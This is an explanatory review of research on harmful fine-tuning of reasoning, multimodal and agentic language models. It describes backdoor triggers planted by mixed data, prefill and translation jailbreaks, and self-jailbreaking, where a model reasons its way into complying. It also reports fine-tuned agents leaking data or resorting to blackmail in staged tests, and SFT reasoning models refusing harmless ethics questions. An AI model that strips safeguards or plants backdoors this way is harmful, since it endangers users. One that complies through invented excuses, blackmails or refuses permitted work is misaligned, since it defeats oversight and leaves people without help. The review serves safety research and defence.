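# Harmful fine-tuning of reasoning, multimodal and agentic models

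## What is harmful fine-tuning, and what is different about models that reason, see or act?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. During pretraining, it learns to continue billions of words of writing, and it can then continue almost any text, including criminal advice. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and answer usefully. This includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and act with care.

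Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset or objective. A company might do this to get answers in its house style or better results on one narrow task. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning that reduces the model's safety, whether an attacker does it deliberately or a well-meaning customer does it without noticing. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the network) are public. Some makers of closed models also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research, warned in a policy brief that this service brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

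Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. It looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimizes the sum of −log p(answer | question; θ + Δθ) over all examples. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. GRPO, one such method, compares several answers to the same prompt. LoRA reduces the resources either kind of fine-tuning needs by training fewer numbers, typically less than 1% as many. It keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices A and B, so that the model uses W + (α/r)BA in place of W, where r is the dimension A and B share and α is a scaling factor.

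### Harmful, mixed and benign data

Most later work on harmful fine-tuning starts from an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, drawn from the uses that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. The figures below are the share of answers that got the worst grade.

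| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 harmless-looking examples that teach obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

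Training on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. A provider's data filter could miss the ten obedience examples, which contained nothing toxic. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them.

An attacker can also mix harmful examples into ordinary data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which even a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise benign dataset damaged safety. Mixed data can also create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears when the input contains a chosen trigger. Qi's team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful answers to requests that contained a trigger and refusals of requests that did not. The trained model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of requests with the trigger, so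 an auditor who did not know the trigger would have seen little wrong.

Benign fine-tuning, which uses data that contain nothing harmful, is the case that should worry ordinary developers, but the evidence on it is less uniform. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, saw models go from near 0% harmful answers to as much as 85.7% after training on 100 benign examples. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found milder effects when they trained four small models on school mathematics, science and reading questions. Safety generally dipped early and then recovered. The two larger models ended about as safe as they began, and one that was initially poor at refusing became safer on average.

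The content of the data seems to explain part of the spread. When Fraser and colleagues trained a small Llama model on its own answers to a set of ordinary questions, it lost far less safety than when they trained it on human answers to the same questions. So further training by itself does little damage, at least in that model, and the damage comes from something in the new data. A developer cannot tell in advance how much safety a model will lose, and has to test it.

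### Why refusals give way so fast

How can ten examples undo a safety effort that used thousands or millions? The leading explanation is that refusal training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this shallow safety alignment. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which a model writes.)

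Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful test requests, and that opening accounted for most of its safety. A version of Llama-2 that had only been pretrained gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when each reply was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were written for the safety-trained model, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time.

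Safety training affects only the opening of a response, for two reasons. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin to help with a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful opening that would be penalized, so the tokens after such an opening get almost no correction.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples causes the largest changes in the opening tokens, which are the weak spot. In Qi and Panda's experiment, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. To test whether the opening tokens were responsible, they repeated the attack with a training objective that penalized changes to the first five tokens. The share of harmful answers ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training. This is good causal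 evidence, but it covers only two model families, from 2023 and 2024.

Later work on benign data fits this idea. Guo and colleagues found that after benign fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rises from layer to layer, but the compliance signal is stronger by the end. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening cut the rate of harmful answers by 50% with no further training. The model has kept what it needs to recognize harm but has lost the link from recognition to refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weights of one model, Qwen3-8B, through benign training. The weights drifted steadily in the direction that openly harmful training would have pushed them. Safety held up fairly well at first and then collapsed, which suggests that the model has a safety margin that benign data can use up.

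Safety training does not have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in a different order suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

### What reasoning, images and tools add

All of this concerns a model that takes in a question and writes an answer. Before answering, a reasoning model also writes a long chain of thought in which it works through the problem. Fine-tuning can change this chain too. SFT can give the model written-out chains to imitate, while RL can score only the final answer and let the chain change freely.

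A reasoning model can be unsafe in its chain of thought, which ordinary safety tests do not check. The chain may spell out a dangerous method that the final answer withholds, so anyone who can see the chain can get the method. The model may also reason its way into complying with a harmful request without any trick from the user, which researchers call self-jailbreaking. And because the chain comes first in the output, a learned tendency to open with a refusal may have to persist through pages of the model's own reasoning before the answer begins.

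A vision-language model (VLM) joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns an image into numbers, a connecting layer maps those numbers into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model processes the image and text together. Fine-tuning can change any of these parts, using sets of images, questions and answers. In the experiment in the last row of the table above, Qi and Zeng's team turned Llama-2 into a VLM, and training it to discuss images also weakened its refusals.

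The typical safety failure in multimodal models is to decline a typed request but comply when the same request appears in an image. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler failure, in which the image and text each look harmless and become harmful only in combination. A filter that checks the image and text separately will pass them.

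An agent works in a loop. It writes a thought, calls a tool (a search engine, an email account, a program that runs code), reads the result, called an observation, and repeats until it finishes the task. Developers fine-tune agents on records of whole loops, so the model learns when to act as well as what to write. The failure that matters is a harmful action, which an agent can take without writing anything harmful. For example, it can send a private file to a stranger with a polite message.

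Tests have to change accordingly. AgentHarm, a benchmark that *AgentAlign* (2025) describes and uses, mostly checks whether the agent made particular tool calls with the right parameters, and records refusals separately. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) measured how often tool-trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B leaked information or resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios. Even training on benign records raised the rate, to 15.5%. The fine-tuned models scored 0% on tests for scheming and faked obedience, so an evaluator who ran only those tests would have missed the increase.

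### How to read a success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or tasks that the model carries out. Papers use the term even when the only "attack" is the fine-tuning itself. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and evaluators test for it with prompts that only sound dangerous, such as the 250 in the XSTest test set. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless, so a low ASR means little without an over-refusal rate.

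ASR and refusal rate do not add up to 100%, because a model can also answer a dangerous question safely, by explaining the risks, or produce gibberish. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both harmful answers and failures to refuse, and in their smallest model the two often moved in opposite directions during training.

Figures from different studies differ for reasons unrelated to safety, the largest being how each study judges success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round safety training, in three ways. One jailbreak, which translates the request into a language with little training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, 62.7% when a trained classifier judged the answers, and 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing they were.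 On one of the three target models, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English.

Better judges only partly help. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven common judges on the same answers and found an agreement of 0.232, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers and found them only slightly better than chance on average. That sample contained only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it probably makes judges look worse than they are on everyday material. However, reported differences often lie in borderline answers. Some papers, including *ShallowDefend* (2026), now give results under several judges.

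A judge also makes different mistakes on different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected ASR as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If two models both give harmful answers half the time, a judge can be right 80% of the time on each and still score them differently. If it catches 90% of one model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, it reports an ASR of 60%. If the figures for the other model are 76% and 16%, it reports 46%, although the true rate is 50% for both.

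The number of tries matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Some test requests are also not harmful. The team found a set that included a question about how to use adult dating apps.

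The measured safety of a fine-tuned model can depend on the random seed and the benchmark. Fraser and colleagues changed only the seed between fine-tuning runs and got a harmful compliance rate of 0.73 in one run and 0.82 in another. A difference of a few points between two defenses, each tested in a single run, is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Vishnubhotla's team trained a Llama model on mathematics and found it safer than the original on one set of harmful requests but less safe on another.

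The most trustworthy comparison tests one model before and after training, with the same requests, judge and number of tries. Even this comparison can mislead when training changes the form of the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions until it answered nearly everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter. The automated judge marked many of those letters as unsafe.

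## How much safety is lost when a model is trained to reason on harmless problems?

Training a model to reason usually makes it less safe, even when every training problem is harmless. Published estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to most of the model's refusals. Much of this variation comes from which models a study compares and whether it evaluates the chain of thought or only the final answer.

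### Three routes compared

Developers have three main ways to make a reasoning model: SFT on written-out solutions, GRPO on problems in mathematics or code, and distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from chains of thought that a stronger teacher model wrote. (Mechanically distillation is also SFT, so the two labels separate datasets more than methods.)

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared models from all three routes with instruct models (ordinary chat models with instruction and safety training) of similar family and size. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the team scored only their final answers. In the table below, toxicity is an automated classifier's score from 0 to 100, and the other rows are percentages.

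| Average over each group | Instruct | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Toxicity, instructions that forbid it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 20.9 | 13.8 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Stereotyped answers, general jailbreak | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
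| Leaks of personal data after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 |

SFT reduced safety the most overall. Even explicit instructions to avoid toxic content barely changed what the SFT models wrote. GRPO models did worst on stereotyping. Distilled models scored close to the instruct models on toxicity and better than them on privacy.

Refusals also went up on ethics questions that the models should answer. These questions ask for a verdict on everyday conduct, such as telling a scared little brother that the dentist is going to hurt. The instruct models almost always gave a verdict, while the SFT models declined 83% of the time. This looks more like trouble with the answer format than caution, because the smallest SFT model declined every short question when it got the question alone, and none when five worked examples came first. On questions about news from after their training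 data ended, where declining is the right response, the GRPO and distilled models declined less often than the instruct models (17% and 8%, against 25%).

### What the averages hide

The instruct column pools all the chat models, but each route has its own counterparts, and some were much more toxic than others to begin with. Comparing each reasoning model with its own counterpart changes the ranking. Under neutral instructions, toxicity rose by about 22 points for GRPO, 18 for SFT and less than 1 for distillation. When the instructions forbid toxicity, SFT still had the largest rise, at 22 points against 14 for GRPO.

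One very small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, also strongly affects the GRPO averages. It gave stereotyped answers 43% of the time under neutral instructions, while the other two GRPO models in that test gave almost none. It declined 46% of the harmless ethics questions, while the other two declined less than 1%. DeepScaleR's developers applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model rather than to the instruct model. The distilled model already gave stereotyped answers 39% of the time and declined 50% of the ethics questions. The two models' toxicity scores are nearly identical, at 23.6 and 23.3. Most of the apparent safety loss from GRPO here was therefore probably present before GRPO began.

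The SFT figures have a different problem. The 1.5B SFT model scored 42.4% on a standard mathematics test, below the 49.8% of its instruct counterpart. Because the model got worse at the task it trained on, it has suffered general damage, and its safety losses are a poor guide to how much safety a model loses when reasoning training succeeds.

Under a general jailbreak, which tells the model to ignore its content policy, all eleven reasoning models gave more stereotyped answers than their counterparts, though several of the increases were a point or less.

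The study's most alarming figure, which covers only distilled models, is a fall from 80% to 20% in the safety score, the share of harmful requests that a model does not carry out. This may overstate how much safety the models lost in training, because DeepSeek built some of its distilled models, including the 14B Qwen one, on base models that had never been through instruction training. Kini and colleagues compare that model with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so part of the gap may be safety that the distilled model never had.

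Kini and colleagues suggest drift as the common cause. They measured how far each reasoning model had moved from its instruct counterpart with the KL divergence, the average of log P(y|x)/Q(y|x) over answers y that the reasoning model writes to a prompt x. P and Q are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the instruct model give to the answer, and the divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. On the ethics questions, the 1.5B models scored 19 after GRPO, 27 after distillation and 410 after SFT, which is also the order of their refusal rates. But the divergence adds up over every token, so a model that writes a long chain of thought scores high even if each token has shifted only a little. The team calls the measure a diagnostic and makes no causal claim.

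### Distillation from a stronger model

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models on five sets of harmful requests. DeepSeek's distilled models were among the three most vulnerable families. The worst case was an attack that added to each request a sentence imitating the start of a model's reasoning. Under this attack, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of requests, and DeepSeek's distilled version did so for 58.6%.

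The team concludes that distilling reasoning data systematically degrades safety, but its results are a bit more mixed. The distilled version of Qwen3-8B resisted a stronger form of the same attack better than the original did (9.0% against 16.1% on one benchmark). When the attacker wrote the opening of the model's reply, the two models performed about the same (37.3% and 36.5%). Distillation from a strong reasoner is a risk to safety, but the outcome depends on the student model and the attack.

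In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could avoid the problem by distilling safe behavior itself. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three small chat models on them with LoRA. The students saw the answers without any chain of thought. On a separate test set of 3,150 prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time.

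| Unsafe answers | Before | Trained on all of o1-mini's answers | Trained on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The Llama rise in the middle column is not statistically significant, but the other two rises persisted across several random seeds. Larger models in the same three families got worse too, by 1 to 8 percentage points.

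The last column suggests that "boundary refusals" are a cause of the safety loss. These answers, about a third of o1-mini's total, engage carefully with a sensitive subject and stop short of anything harmful. With them removed, two of the three students ended up safer than they started. The filter also shrank the training set by roughly two fifths, which could explain a smaller loss of safety but not an improvement.

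A boundary answer may teach a small student model to start answering prompts it would have refused outright, even though it lacks the teacher's judgment about where to stop. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found something similar in chat models. In their tests, ordinary harmless data did little damage, but safety fell sharply when training taught a model to answer prompts it would previously have refused.

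All three students lost 4 to 9 points on a school mathematics test, whether or not the boundary answers were filtered out. Some of the safety loss was a side effect of greater competence. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers in Swahili were incoherent or off topic. That share fell after training, and the share of unsafe answers rose by about as much.

### When the teacher is the model itself

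A developer can also use one model as both teacher and student, which is called self-distillation. This is attractive because it needs no human-written answers and can improve reasoning. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) repeated this process many times and tracked its effect on safety. Each round works as follows.

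1. The model receives a request together with a short extra cue and writes an answer. In this role it is the teacher.
2. The same model without the cue is the student. Training adjusts its weights so that, at each position in the answer, its probabilities for the next token move toward the teacher's.
3. The updated model takes both roles in the next round and writes new answers.

For a request x, a cue f and an answer y, the student minimizes the sum over positions t of KL(π(·|x, f, y before t) ‖ π(·|x, y before t)), where π is the current model. The teacher's distribution, which is the one conditioned on the cue, is held fixed within each step. The cue is normally useful feedback or a hint, but here it was a word of praise or an irrelevant remark about owls. Neither made the original models more willing to comply.

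In the main experiments, the models trained on 20 harmful requests that they had initially refused or answered safely. Over successive rounds they began to comply, and the change spread to harmful requests they had never trained on. On a benchmark of 440 such requests, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3, both with 14 billion parameters. In a variant where the student writes the answer without the cue and the teacher only scores the words, compliance rose less but still reached 47% to 73%. A cue that asked the model not to help left safety intact or improved it. Replacing the fixed cue with comments from simulated users also raised compliance. Qwen3's compliance reached as much as 55% when the users praised its answers, which at first were refusals, and 64% when they only said beforehand how they liked explanations presented.

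The controls are good evidence that repetition is responsible. Compliance fell slightly after plain SFT on the same 20 safe answers, and it did not rise when the original model remained the teacher throughout. It rose only when each new model became the next teacher.

The likely mechanism is shallow safety alignment, the dependence of refusals on the first few tokens of an answer. The cue slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities for those tokens. The student learns the shifted probabilities, the next teacher starts from them, and the cue shifts them further. Most of the measured drift was in the opening tokens, which fits this account. If training goes on long enough, the model writes gibberish. Larger models drifted more. The 0.6B Qwen3 became slightly safer, while compliance rose by 64 points in the 32B version. Scores in mathematics and instruction-following stayed flat, so ordinary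 capability tests would not have revealed the problem.

This may not fully apply to harmless training, because the requests in the main experiments were harmful and only the answers were safe. Once a model starts to drift, its new answers to those requests are no longer safe, so later rounds train on worse material than the first. A developer who read the outputs would probably notice the change.

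The version with harmless requests is harder to spot, and the evidence on it is less settled. In preliminary runs, randomly generated harmless requests caused no drift. When the team searched for harmless requests whose training updates would push the model toward compliance, drift appeared, and compliance reached 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. When they instead chose the harmless requests that their method rated least risky, Qwen3 became a little safer, but Phi-4's compliance still rose from 26% to 55%. The Phi-4 result seems at odds with the preliminary runs and suggests that nobody can yet say which harmless data are safe for this kind of training.

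These are also peak figures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues discarded runs that collapsed into gibberish and reported each remaining run at its most compliant point. They have not tested whether the drift appears when the method is used to improve coding or mathematics, as a developer would use it.

### Thinking on and thinking off

Some reasoning models let the user switch the chain of thought off. Comparing the two modes is a clean test because the weights, training data and judge stay the same. Li and colleagues did this on a benchmark of harmful requests that includes many jailbreaks, and counted a response as unsafe if either the chain or the answer contained harmful content. The figures are percentages of unsafe responses.

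| Model | Thinking on: chain | Thinking on: answer | Thinking on: either | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.8 | 13.3 | 21.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.9 | 9.3 | 15.4 | 6.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.6 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 |
| Average | 10.9 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 9.3 |

Thinking makes these models look considerably less safe when the chain is judged along with the answer, with an unsafe rate of 16.3% against 9.3% with thinking off. If only the final answers count, as in Kini and colleagues' study, the gap shrinks to 10.8% against 9.3%. In many cases the model wrote something harmful in its chain and then refused, which matters mainly where users can read the chain. Qwen3-32B's final answers, however, were also nearly twice as likely to be unsafe with thinking on. GLM-4.5-Air was safer with thinking on.

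Thinking clearly helps against attacks in which the user writes the opening of the model's reply, as some interfaces allow. These attacks directly exploit shallow safety training, but a model that reasons after the planted opening has a chance to reconsider. Under this kind of attack, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe responses to a standard set of harmful requests 35.2% of the time with thinking off and never with thinking on.

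However, comparing a model with thinking on and off does not measure how much safety it lost in reasoning training, because the model has been through that training either way. The distilled models in the study were less safe in both modes, so at least some of their loss is in the weights and would remain if the developer removed the chain of thought.

### Do newer models lose less?

The three safest models in Li and colleagues' ranking of open releases up to December 2025 were all reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models to reason about its safety rules before answering. Alibaba released two reasoning versions of the same 30B Qwen design a few months apart, which allows a closer comparison. Under the stronger attack on the request, the April 2025 version gave unsafe responses 16.8% of the time and the July version 2.0%.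 When the attacker wrote the opening of the reply, the rates were 35.0% and 15.2%.

Newer models are not necessarily safer. Seed-OSS-36B, GLM-4.5-Air and openPangu-7B, all released between July and September 2025, ranked below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from 2024, in safety. Mistral's December 2025 release came in instruct and reasoning versions, and the reasoning version was consistently less safe.

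Safety reasoning probably explains some of the good results, but the ranking can't show how much. OpenAI released gpt-oss only in finished form, so outsiders have no version without the safety training to compare it with. The judge was also a Qwen model, which may treat Qwen's style of answer differently from other developers'. The gap between the two 30B Qwen releases is better evidence, because it is large and the family, size and judge are the same. It suggests that how much safety a model loses in reasoning training depends heavily on what else the developer trains for, though adding safety training can reduce reasoning ability.

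## Why does a reasoning model help with requests it recognizes as harmful?

Many reasoning models write in their chain of thought that a request is illegal or dangerous, and then carry it out. The best-supported explanation is that reasoning training makes the model more compliant, and the long chain of thought gives it room to generate justifications for complying. This does not explain every failure, and researchers disagree about the point at which refusal fails.

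### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science or code with SFT, RL or both. They gave each model the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without a jailbreak, and 500 tokens to think. GPT-5 graded the final answers from 1 to 5, and any grade above 1 counted as a successful attack. The ASR was below 5% for the models before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% after it.

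A grade of 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one real detail, so these rates are higher than they would be under a stricter judge. The same threshold applied to both groups, though, and the gap between them is very large. The s1.1 series gives the clearest comparison because its developers trained Qwen2.5 chat models on only about 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle solutions. The 7B version had an ASR of 80.2%.

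The models could still tell that the requests were harmful. When asked to label each request safe or unsafe, they chose "unsafe" 95–99% of the time. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because every request was harmful and a model that labeled everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The chains of thought are better evidence, because in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases the model wrote in its chain of thought that the request was harmful or illegal.

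The model then usually made an excuse for helping. It assumed that the user was a security professional or a student, that the question was hypothetical or for a story, that helping might do some good, or that the law might allow an exception. None of this was in the request. GPT-5 searched the chains for such sentences, with a precision of 93.9% and a recall of 93.0% on 250 chains that the team labeled by hand.

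Depending on the model, 20–60% of the unsafe answers followed a chain of thought with at least one excuse, so self-jailbreaking does not explain the other 40–80%.

The models did not copy the excuses from their training data. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 data for common phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" and found none. The excuses also work as ordinary jailbreaks. Adding them to the harmful requests got past the safety training of the original Qwen model and chat models from other families.

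### One chain of thought, step by step

When asked how to build a website promoting racist violence, s1.1-7B began its chain of thought by restating the task and planning the work. It then wrote that such a site is illegal in many places, and in the next sentence suggested a mock site for educational purposes. It went on to write that the user seemed to want a real site, and that they might be curious or writing a story.

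In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly recognized that the request was harmful, but each time it found a reason to continue. After a reminder to be careful, it suggested that the user was a student of extremism, and then that the site was satire. It decided to give the technical steps with warnings attached. Its final answer opened by calling the project illegal and unethical, then began a step-by-step guide.

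### Measuring the change inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To find the direction for a trait, researchers average the activations when the model shows the trait and subtract the average when it does not. Yong and Bach extracted two directions from the original Qwen model, using 100 questions from XSTest and instructions that pushed the model toward or away from each trait. The compliance direction separates helping from refusing, and the perceived-harmfulness direction separates calling a request unsafe from calling it safe. The two are nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction.

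The projection score at layer l is ⟨h_l, v_l⟩ / ‖V‖, where h_l is the activation at the last token of a sentence, v_l is the direction at that layer, and V is the directions of all layers joined into one vector. A higher score means the model's activations express the trait more strongly.

The compliance score at the end of a harmful request, before the model had written anything, was strongly positive for s1.1-7B and strongly negative for the original Qwen model. So the shift toward compliance happens before the model writes any excuse for complying. This shift may not be specific to reasoning training, since *DataShield* (2026) proposes the same cause for the safety loss of chat models after benign fine-tuning.

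The team then tested the effect of the excuses in 102 hand-labeled cases from s1.1-7B. They stopped the chain of thought at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had the model rewrite that sentence until GPT-5 no longer classed it as an excuse. The earlier reasoning stayed the same, so any difference came from the rewritten sentence.

| Change in score across the sentence | Compliance | Perceived harmfulness |
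|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Each of the two scores moved in the same direction for all six kinds of excuse. Assuming good intent lowered perceived harmfulness most (−4.1), and speculating about the law lowered it least (−1.9).

A change in activations does not necessarily lead to an unsafe answer, and a sentence about writing a story might lower a harmfulness score just because of its topic. The team therefore also added the perceived-harmfulness direction back into the activations right after the excuse. Without this, about 90% of the answers gave at least an outline of how to do the harmful thing. With it, the model refused more often as the added direction was made stronger. The model can still refuse after making its excuse, which is good evidence that perceived harm affects the outcome, but does not prove that losing it caused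 the model to comply.

The harmfulness score is useful only for tracking changes, because its absolute level on the StrongREJECT requests came out as "safe" or "unsafe" depending on whether the team computed the direction from response tokens or prompt tokens.

### Repair with 50 examples

Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model with 50 examples of safety reasoning mixed into the training data. Each example has a reasoning chain that identifies the policy the request breaks, followed by a refusal. They did the same with a Llama-3-8B model that they had trained to reason on the same data. The table gives the ASR in percent.

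| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 examples | Llama reasoning model | With 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| StrongREJECT, attacker writes the reply's opening | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak (many kinds of jailbreak) | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The repaired s1.1-7B did as well as before on mathematics and science tests. Using all 1,000 examples from the same set was barely better than using 50, and left the Llama model with attack success rates of 7.8% on StrongREJECT and 21.4% on WildJailbreak. Yong and Bach conclude that resisting jailbreaks requires examples that contain jailbreaks.

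About 37% of the repaired model's safe outputs still contained a failed attempt at self-jailbreaking. Its compliance score had dropped, so the 50 examples seem to have made the model less likely to act on its excuses without stopping it from making them. This suggests that the shift toward compliance is the more basic problem, since excuses do more damage in a model that already leans toward helping.

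### Has the model simply forgotten its safety training?

Training a network on new material can overwrite what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If forgetting alone explained why reasoning models help with harmful requests, these models would be worse at recognizing harm, any further training would do similar damage, and thinking before answering would make little difference.

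The evidence is mostly against the first prediction. Yong and Bach and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) both report that the model recognizes harmful intent, then overrides that judgment later in the chain. Even for chat models trained on ten harmful examples, *RefusalGuard* (2026) concludes that generic forgetting does not adequately explain the loss.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of the second prediction in *When Thinking Backfires*. They trained eight models on school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and also on the same problem texts with the mathematics question replaced by one the model could answer by copying a phrase. The share of harmful answers rose by 5.3 percentage points on average after the mathematics training and changed by only −0.05 points after the copying training.

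That average combines opposite effects, however. Copying alone raised the rate by 7.2 points in Mistral-7B and 13.3 points in Mixtral, most of the 11.3- and 16.6-point increases they showed from mathematics. The other six models all became slightly safer after copying. Forgetting may therefore explain much of the increase in the Mistral family and little of it in the other models.

As for the third prediction, Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 23.1% of requests with thinking on and 7.6% with it off. The weights are the same in both modes, so forgetting cannot explain the difference.

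Some evidence still supports forgetting. After mathematics training, Qwen3-4B's activations separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly. With thinking off, an internal refusal score fell by 44% at the empty slot where the chain of thought would have gone. DeepSeek's distilled models are also less safe even when they do not think, as the last section described.

### Do reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons?

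Yan and colleagues propose a more specific kind of forgetting, which they call reasoning-induced misalignment. In their account, reasoning and refusal depend on some of the same neurons, so training that strengthens one weakens the other. If so, the damage should be concentrated in the shared neurons, and safety should fall as reasoning improves.

To find neurons that matter for safety, researchers compared activations on harmful requests with activations on the same requests plus an openly stated criminal motive, which makes the model much more likely to refuse. Setting these neurons to zero raised the share of harmful answers by 13.3 percentage points, while disabling the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.2. Disabling the safety neurons also cut mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random neurons. So safety and mathematics rely on some of the same neurons,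 although the results would look the same if the model needed those neurons for every task.

They also tracked the overlap during training with a score called reciprocal activation shift, 2ab/(a + b), where a is how much the neurons' activations shrink on harmful requests and b is how much they grow on mathematics. The score is high only when both are large. Across four models, its correlation with the rise in harmful answers averaged 0.65, against 0.23 for the KL divergence. But the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.89 between models, and each one was calculated from few checkpoints.

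The same paper has the strongest evidence that the competition is avoidable. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the chains of thought in a mathematics dataset in two ways, keeping the answers correct. One version contained lazy habits, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess or falling back on familiar patterns, and the other had these habits removed. Training on the lazy chains made all eight models less safe, by about 15 points on average. Training on the clean chains made five of the eight safer, but the average gain of about 2 points came almost entirely from Mixtral.

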